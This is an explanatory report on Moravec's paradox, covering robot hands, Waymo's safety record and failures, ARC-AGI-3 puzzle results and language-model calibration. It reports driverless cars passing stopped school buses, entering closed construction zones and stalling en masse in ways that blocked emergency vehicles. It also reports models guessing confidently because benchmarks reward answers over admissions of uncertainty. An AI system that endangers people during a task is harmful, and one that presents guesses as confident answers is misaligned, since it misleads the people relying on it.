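Most demonstrations come from remote operation. A person may move one robot arm while a second copies it, or wear a virtual-reality headset and use hand controllers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes people recording the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Brooks had already pointed out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) that companies pay people to do this for thousands of hours, at a cost academic researchers can't match.

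Simulation is a cheaper source of training data, because software can vary the scene as often as the developer likes. For one set of simulated tests, *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026) trained its model on 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes and 25,000 in heavily randomized ones. But a simulator has to calculate how objects bend, slip and stick, and the robot learns any errors in those calculations.

Video of people working is the most plentiful source of training data for robots. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, according to a press report that Brooks quotes. The robotics company Figure also plans to teach its humanoids from first-person video. A camera can record where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

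Touch data is scarce partly because the equipment to record it is poor. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that the human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none of these fingertips can withstand heavy use. Holson adds that remote operators have no good standard way to feel the forces on the robot's wrists, and can hardly control its fingers beyond opening and closing the hand. Their demonstrations therefore record little of what a skilled person's hands do.

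### Can more data produce dexterity?

Brooks thinks humanoid robots trained in this way will not become dexterous. Their makers hope to sell one machine that can take over any manual job, which requires something close to human hands. Brooks calls the idea that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none is strong and durable enough for industrial work. The most common robot hand is still a 1960s design with two parallel fingers that open and close.

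Companies point out that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks's main reply is that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short overlapping frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed by studying what people need to hear to understand speech. This suggests that a vast collection of video won't be enough to teach robots to use their hands if it leaves out force and touch.

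The argument about prepared data is weaker for images than for speech. Brooks relies on convolutional networks, whose structure partly imitates the visual system. But many newer image encoders cut the picture into patches and learn most of the rest, and they work very well. His point about missing information is stronger, because a network can't learn how much force a task needs from recordings that contain no information about force.

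The argument also applies to some handling tasks more than others. Holson notes that towels and T-shirts need neither strong wrists nor sensitive fingers. A robot can pinch, pull and spread the cloth, check its grip visually, and still get a good result if it is one to three centimetres off. Shirt folding is therefore a poor test of Brooks's view, even though the companies like to show it. Holson's list of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do includes hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, with at least one button fastened, and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

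Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His claim covers only today's humanoids and the way companies train them. A robot that became dexterous after training on a lot of touch data would support his claim.

Researchers who expect scale to work can point to performance in unfamiliar conditions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that outperformed earlier ones on every such test, with larger margins on the harder tests. The report argues that coping with clutter, new camera angles and unfamiliar arm positions requires large-scale training on data from many robots. StarVLA, one of the models used for comparison, scored 95.7% when only the lighting or the background changed, but 52.5% when the camera moved and 49.8% when the robot started in a different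 state.

### Measured success rates

A demonstration video is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. Newman warns that it may show the one success in 100 attempts, that the company may have arranged the scene to avoid difficulties, and that editing can make the robot look faster and more reliable. Companies have fewer opportunities to do this at public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, and videos from these contests showed him both impressive feats and spectacular failures.

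*π0.5* (2025) provides the best evidence of robots working in unfamiliar homes. It describes a model that Physical Intelligence tested in three real homes that were not in its training data. The model succeeded at putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, and it performed about as well as it did in the mock rooms used for more controlled tests. This is good evidence that varied training data helps robots work in new places. However, none of the three tasks requires delicate finger movements, and the results from the homes measure progress through a task, which can give credit for an unfinished job.

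A robot's success at folding clothes can depend heavily on the amount of training data and the choice of model. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on folding a pair of shorts, with 50 attempts each under familiar conditions. After training on 100 demonstrations, none of the models succeeded. After 200, the model π0 succeeded in 52% of attempts, while the other three still never did. This is mixed evidence for the view that scale will solve the problem, because more data raised the success rate of only one model.

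More recent work has made folding more reliable, but usually with clothes that the robot has already practised on. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports using 6.5 hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to fold clothes, compared with 16 minutes to teach it to pick up fruit. The robot succeeded at picking up fruit every time. The paper states that the test used the same objects as the training and changed only their arrangement.

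The meaning of "unfamiliar" also varies a lot. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the unfamiliar condition was a polo shirt lying off-centre, where the robot had not seen one before. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the T-shirt started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to untangle it. The robot could earn up to 5 points for a square shape and few wrinkles.

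Even a small change can make a weaker model fail. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested ACT, an older and simpler imitation method, on real robots. ACT succeeded in 18% of trials in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. With towels, its successes fell from two in five trials to none.

Scores for long tasks can overstate how often a robot finishes the whole task. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a new model called VLAct scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks. It scored 82.5% on long, unfamiliar ones, a large improvement over the 47.5% scored by a model without the same preparation. But the scores for long tasks included partial credit for each completed step. Clearing a table had three steps, and VLAct's score of 86.6% over ten runs amounts to 26 steps out of 30. The four missed steps could have been spread over two to four runs, so VLAct cleared the whole table in six to eight of the ten runs.

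Such tests typically use ten runs, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

General-purpose language models can also direct robots through a harness, the software that feeds them inputs and carries out their actions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists a score of 92.1% for GPT-6 Astra on the RoboMME benchmark, where the best leaderboard entry had 60.8%. Such models do especially well on tasks that depend on memory or on understanding what things are. But on three broader benchmarks, which cover several domains or require the robot to explore, the best models scored between 16.8% and 23.2%.

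### Driverless cars

Driving also requires a machine to see and move, and machines now do it on a large scale. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that perception and movement must be the last abilities machines acquire.

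Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the parts of five urban areas where it operates. The table shows vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

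Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but a more independent study found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study isn't completely independent, because the mileage and crash reports came from the companies.

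The study compares Waymo with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it doesn't establish that Waymo is safer than a careful and sober driver. It covers surface streets but not freeways, the cities have little snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. The estimate of injury crashes involving human drivers also depends on a correction for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. These limitations could change the exact figure, but they couldn't plausibly account for a reduction as large as 82%.

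Driving is easier than handling objects in several ways. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, so it doesn't need a sense of touch. Its software controls little more than steering and speed, while a hand's joints can move in about two dozen ways. Roads have standard markings and written rules. When the software's confidence is low, the car can usually slow down or stop, but a robot that stops halfway through catching a falling glass won't catch it.

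### Simple situations that driverless cars got wrong

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped, but then drove around the front of the bus, close to where children were getting off, and past the stop sign extended from its side. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the incident and opens an investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

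Waymo's cars detected the buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road. Like the chat assistants that recommended walking to the car wash, it gave an ordinary consideration more weight than the decisive one. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles by updating their software, and reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

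The update, which Waymo completed in November 2025, did not end the problem. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

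People also pass school buses illegally. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* includes a statement from Waymo, which says it is better than human drivers around school buses and that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's vehicles had committed at least two dozen there by that January. But there are far more human drivers, and the rates can't be compared without knowing how many buses each group met. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA began examining on 9 November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of Waymo's violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

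A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed about 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests are normally spread out because traffic lights fail one at a time, but that day about 30% of the city lost power at once. Waymo said the requests came in "a concentrated spike", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

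The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible rule for a single car, but it blocks the streets when hundreds of cars follow it at once. Crash statistics hardly reflect this harm because a stopped car can delay an ambulance without causing a collision.

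Road works have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix six times drove past signs closing the ramps to freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones closing off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, that the software failed to recognise the construction zone or that it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated all the affected cars by the end of June, but in November three more of its cars entered a closed section of freeway, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction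 zone incidents*. The comparison showing Waymo's low crash rates on surface streets leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show that the cars are safe there.

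## Does human ease predict machine difficulty?

Driverless cars are evidence against the idea that machines will master perception and movement last, while clumsy robot hands are evidence for it. More examples of either kind won't settle the question, because people choose which ones to mention.

Narayanan's main objection to Moravec's paradox concerns the choice of tasks. In AI as Normal Technology, he describes how one could test the paradox by rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings. The result depends on the sample. Some tasks, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines. Programmers solve thousands of these, but they get little attention. Other tasks, such as identifying hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, are hard for both. People seldom discuss these either,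 because researchers make so little progress on them.

People who discuss AI mostly think about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Soccer, for example, is easy for people but hard for machines, and it attracts researchers because human players show that the skill can be learned. Companies invest in web search, which machines do easily and people find hard, because it saves a lot of human work.

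The choice of which tasks to study can make human and machine difficulty look related when they are not. As an invented example, suppose we rate 16 tasks from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very hard), once for people and once for machines, with exactly one task for each combination of ratings. The correlation between the two ratings is zero. If researchers ignore the four tasks rated 1 or 2 on both scales and the four rated 3 or 4 on both, the correlation among the remaining eight is −0.8.

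| Difficulty for people (invented) | Average difficulty for machines, all 16 tasks | Average difficulty for machines, remaining 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The eight remaining tasks average 2.5 on both scales. The products of their deviations from that average add up to −8, and the squared deviations add up to 10 on each scale, so the correlation is −8/10 = −0.8. Someone who knew only these eight tasks would think the two scales had a strong negative relationship in general.

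The law would be of little use for forecasting, though. Four of the eight tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. The two that people rate 1 have machine ratings of 3 and 4, and so do the two that people rate 2. The human ratings of these four tasks therefore don't help predict which one machines will master first.

The example shows only that selection could produce the pattern. Narayanan hasn't collected a sample of tasks either, so his explanation is as untested as the rule he criticises. There may be no right sample to collect, because anyone can make the correlation positive by adding a thousand variants of tic-tac-toe and a thousand impossible feats to the list.

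Leaving tasks out also makes sense for some purposes. Someone forecasting job losses can ignore work that nobody can do and work that software already does for almost nothing. Among the remaining tasks, those that people find easy may tend to be hard for machines, but partly because machines have already taken over many of the tasks that were easy for both.

Doubts about the rule are older than Moravec's book. In a 1983 essay on the history of disputes in AI, Allen Newell, another founder of the field, called it a myth that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate while abilities people share with animals, such as recognition, are very hard. He was discussing how research on problem solving and research on pattern recognition had drifted apart. His remark was about what researchers had come to believe, so it fits Narayanan's suspicion but doesn't test it.

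### Studies that measure both difficulties

A better test measures how hard each task is for both people and models. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published one in Nature in 2024, using now-old models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They chose questions whose difficulty for people they could estimate, such as sums with more or fewer digits to carry and anagrams of different lengths. The models made more errors on the questions that people find harder, which is the opposite of what the strong version of Moravec's paradox implies. But the models also made some errors on the easiest questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. Google DeepMind's test of easy questions showed that newer models still make some errors on them.

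In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, know, want and feel. They gave 22 models 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, most of them adapted from psychologists' tests. They measured how hard each type is for people by how often two trained annotators independently chose the same answer.

On most question types, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate of human agreement. But on several, the annotators agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged 30% to 80%. The gap was widest on questions about what someone else can perceive, where the annotators always agreed and the models averaged less than 30%. Tong and colleagues regard this as an instance of Moravec's paradox.

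Several problems weaken the cluster as evidence. Two graduate students can agree on an answer that took them both some effort, so agreement measures how clear a question is rather than how easy it is. The averages include small models from 2023, and all the models were told to answer without written reasoning. Earlier benchmarks had not used most of the types in the cluster. Models mostly scored between 90% and 100% on the older types, perhaps because they had trained on similar questions. For one spatial task, Tong and colleagues produced new questions by swapping the nouns in five examples, so a model that misread one layout would fail many questions.

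Still, old models account for only part of the mismatch between human and machine difficulty. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children learn to understand fairly late, but only 62% on questions about what a person can know from what they have seen, which children master earlier.

These results are compatible with Zhou's if human difficulty predicts machine difficulty well among tasks of the same kind but poorly across different kinds. A long sum is harder than a short one with nearly any method of adding, but there is no similar reason for a sum to be harder or easier than a question about what someone can see.

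Economists studying effort often pay people to do small, tedious tasks. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) examined whether participants could secretly leave these tasks to a language model. They ran 23 models 20 times on each of eight tasks, shown as screenshots. Every model added three numbers correctly every time. On average, the models found the pair of numbers that sums to 10 in 97.6% of attempts, decoded letters in 94.1%, continued number sequences in 90.0% and transcribed distorted text in 77.4%. But they correctly copied a string of special characters in only 37.0% of attempts, counted the zeros in a table in 27.2% and solved a small Sudoku in 25.0%.

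Belotti and colleagues point out that economists had considered addition demanding, while counting zeros takes little thought. That seems to fit Moravec's paradox, but the hardest task was Sudoku, which also takes people more thought than adding three numbers. The study has no human scores, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it. It also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and a Sudoku may well need more.

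The models also differed more than the averages show. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. Someone who picked the best model for each task would have averaged 93.1%. So even in the spring of 2026, tasks considered hard for machines were often hard for most of the models in the study, but not all of them.

### Puzzles that people can solve

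ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It is a better test of prediction because the foundation chose tasks that people could do and then published AI scores for months. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, describes every ARC benchmark as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation therefore deliberately picked its puzzles from one of Narayanan's four groups. Low AI scores at release were not evidence for Moravec's paradox for this reason, but how long they stayed low is more informative.

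In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

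About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level, which is a loose standard for calling a game easy. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Some people gave up after a few minutes, so the figures partly reflect patience. They still don't support the blogger Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90%.

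The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI takes, the score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. (At launch it was the second-best player, and the foundation relaxed it in April.) An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. In official runs it would actually get nothing, because the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, in this case 50.

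Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, gets 6.7% for that game.

The low scores in March didn't come from models solving everything slowly, although the squaring means that slow play can also produce a low score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which is what a model would get by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one game out of 13. A model that took four times as many actions as people but finished every level would have scored over 6%.

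### From under 1% to 100%

Two months after the release, models still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single action did without working out its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring in order to copy a target picture. The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves on a nonexistent paddle and bricks.

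Scores then rose quickly. The table gives two sets of scores. In the official set, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the other, the software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and a summary of the game so far.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Own notes only | Reasoning and history kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
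| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December.

Open models improved too. The foundation also runs a competition in which every entry has to work offline on a single GPU. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the winner of its first milestone prize scored 1.21%. The final winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that the runner-up was 1.40 points behind. However, competitors can build software specifically for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence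 of general ability than the official ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning kept between moves, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Instead, models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

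People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. The foundation's September headline would have been quite different if it had defined efficiency by money instead of actions.

### Memory, notation and training

Part of the improvement came from keeping models' earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI tested it with two of OpenAI's own settings. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off.

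François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts settings like these if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but he objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. This distinction seems reasonable. The human testers remembered what they had just been thinking, and they would surely have done worse if they had started every move with only written notes. The official score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it is an odd basis for comparing them with people.

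For GPT-6 Astra, this memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of thinking. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none when its reasoning and history were kept, compared with 62.7% at the maximum setting in the official harness. There was presumably little reasoning to keep at the lowest setting, so much of the benefit may have come from a better record of the game. On the games Astra solved both ways, it also needed about half as many tokens when the record was kept.

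Memory can't explain all of the improvement, because scores in the official harness also rose from 0.50% to 81.2% within the year. One visible change is in the models' notes. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One line might record the turn and the player's coordinates, direction and items, and another might list, in order, the exact changes to make to each mechanism. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding its way, fighting and predicting the patrols, plus one that checked its predictions against the screen.

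These models seem to have made up for a gap in spatial intuition by turning the scene into something more like mathematics, which they were already very good at. People presumably don't play this way, so the models' success doesn't show that they have acquired the intuition that makes the games manageable for people, but it does show that a machine may not need it. The method depends on describing the scene completely with a short list of objects and coordinates, which can't be done for a crumpled shirt.

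Researchers disagree about whether seeing the games was ever the main problem. When Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, and 6 when it could also write code. People needed about 10. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, is the bottleneck.

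The foundation had concluded in April that perception wasn't the limit. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, so it could evidently play from the data it received. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. Neither this argument nor Banwait's is very strong. The Duke harness let the model run Python on its record of the game, and the code may have supplied spatial relations that the model couldn't find in the numbers. Banwait tried each form once, with one model, on an introductory level. The errors from May fit the foundation's view better, at least for some games, since Opus 4.7 correctly identified the container's rotation but still couldn't work out how to use it.

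Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Results on Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, suggest that Opus 5's gains were narrower than the jump to 30.2% implies. It scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

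Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used. The suspicion has a precedent in the foundation's test of Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark. The model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which the prompt had not mentioned.

The Witness result concerns one model in July, and it doesn't establish that the later scores of 99.9% and 100% reflect equally narrow abilities. Those scores are on private games, so models couldn't simply have memorised the solutions. Even if training on similar games explains most of the progress, that progress still counts against Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule, because a forecaster wants to know whether machines will be able to do a task, including through deliberate training. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so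 someone who expected fast progress wherever feedback is automatic would have made a better forecast than someone who relied on how easy the games are for humans.

### A law, a tendency or a list of gaps

The history of the ARC benchmarks can be read as supporting Moravec's paradox or contradicting it. The puzzles in each new version took people longer, but AI systems solved them sooner after release. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and that benchmark remained unsolved from 2019 to 2024. They need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and The Decoder described that benchmark as effectively saturated a year after its release in March 2025. The median successful attempt at a whole ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on that benchmark within six months.

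But the ARC-AGI benchmarks came out in different years, and AI improved much faster in 2026 than in 2019. Comparing a single model's scores avoids that problem. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark that takes people the least time was also the easiest for the model. The comparison is imperfect because developers had had years to train on the older formats, but it shows that the apparent support for the paradox could come entirely from the benchmarks' release dates.

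Moravec's paradox does not hold as a law. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in half a year, and models nearly caught up with adults on the BabyVision picture puzzles in about the same amount of time. Driverless cars are in commercial service, while plenty of office work still needs people.

A weaker claim is that tasks people find easy *tend* to be hard for machines. This is difficult to state precisely because whether it holds depends on which tasks are compared. Within one kind of task, those that are easier for people are usually easier for machines too. Across different kinds, how hard a task is for people seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, which is close to Erdil's view.

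A list of specific gaps, each with a date, a model and a harness, holds up best. "AI can't solve puzzle games that people can" was a fair summary in May 2026 but false in September. "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September when it could keep only its own notes" is still true. Such a list can also record gaps that close unevenly, like the one on car wash questions, which some models had closed by July and others hadn't.

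Forecasting from a list of gaps requires a reason why a gap should close or last. Extending a simple trend worked fairly well for ARC-AGI-3. In July, when the best score he knew of was 7.8%, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would have the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. He was right for models that keep their reasoning, but too optimistic for the official harness. One success is weak evidence for this method, which would have failed badly in the spring, when scores were flat.

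In July, ARC Prize still described its games as easy for humans and hard for AI. But Faisal reports that its ARC-AGI-4 benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas, which most people don't find easy.

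## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

When a language model misreads a clock or recommends walking to the car wash, its prose is usually as assured as when it is right. Calling such a model confident can mean that it gives its answer a high probability, that it reports a high figure when someone asks how sure it is, or only that its wording expresses no doubt.

A model's probability for an answer comes from its token probabilities. If it gives "walk" a probability of 90% as the next word and "drive" 10%, its confidence in "walk" is 90%. This measure of confidence is harder to use for longer answers. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 99% has a probability of only 37%. Much of the other 63% may belong to different wordings of the same answer.

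Stated confidence is a figure such as "95%" that the model writes after its answer. The model generates this figure the same way as any other text, so the figure may not match the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer.

Tone is the least informative of the three. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Answers that vary this much suggest that no date had a high probability. A reader who saw only one answer couldn't tell, because a date reads the same whether the model gave it a probability of 10% or 99%.

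### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when they forecast an 80% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

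ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. The table shows this calculation for 100 invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 | 12.5 |
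| All | 100 | 66 | 66% | – | 19.5 |

The ECE is 19.5 percentage points, or 0.195. Nearly all of it comes from overconfidence, since the model was underconfident only in the 60% group, and only slightly.

A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. If this model had stated 66% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figures to find the 34 wrong answers. ECE also doesn't measure how many false statements a model makes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

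### Why guessing pays

Language models are better calibrated after the first stage of training than they sound. The penalty in that stage is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual continuation. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage, but reinforcement learning then made its calibration worse.

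A calibrated model can still produce many hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, the error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many the data leaves out. Kalai and colleagues assume the training data has no mistakes, so cleaning up the data wouldn't solve the problem.

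The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* points by answering, which is more than 0 however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

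Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, the tester should therefore set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while at 70% confidence it is −0.2 points.

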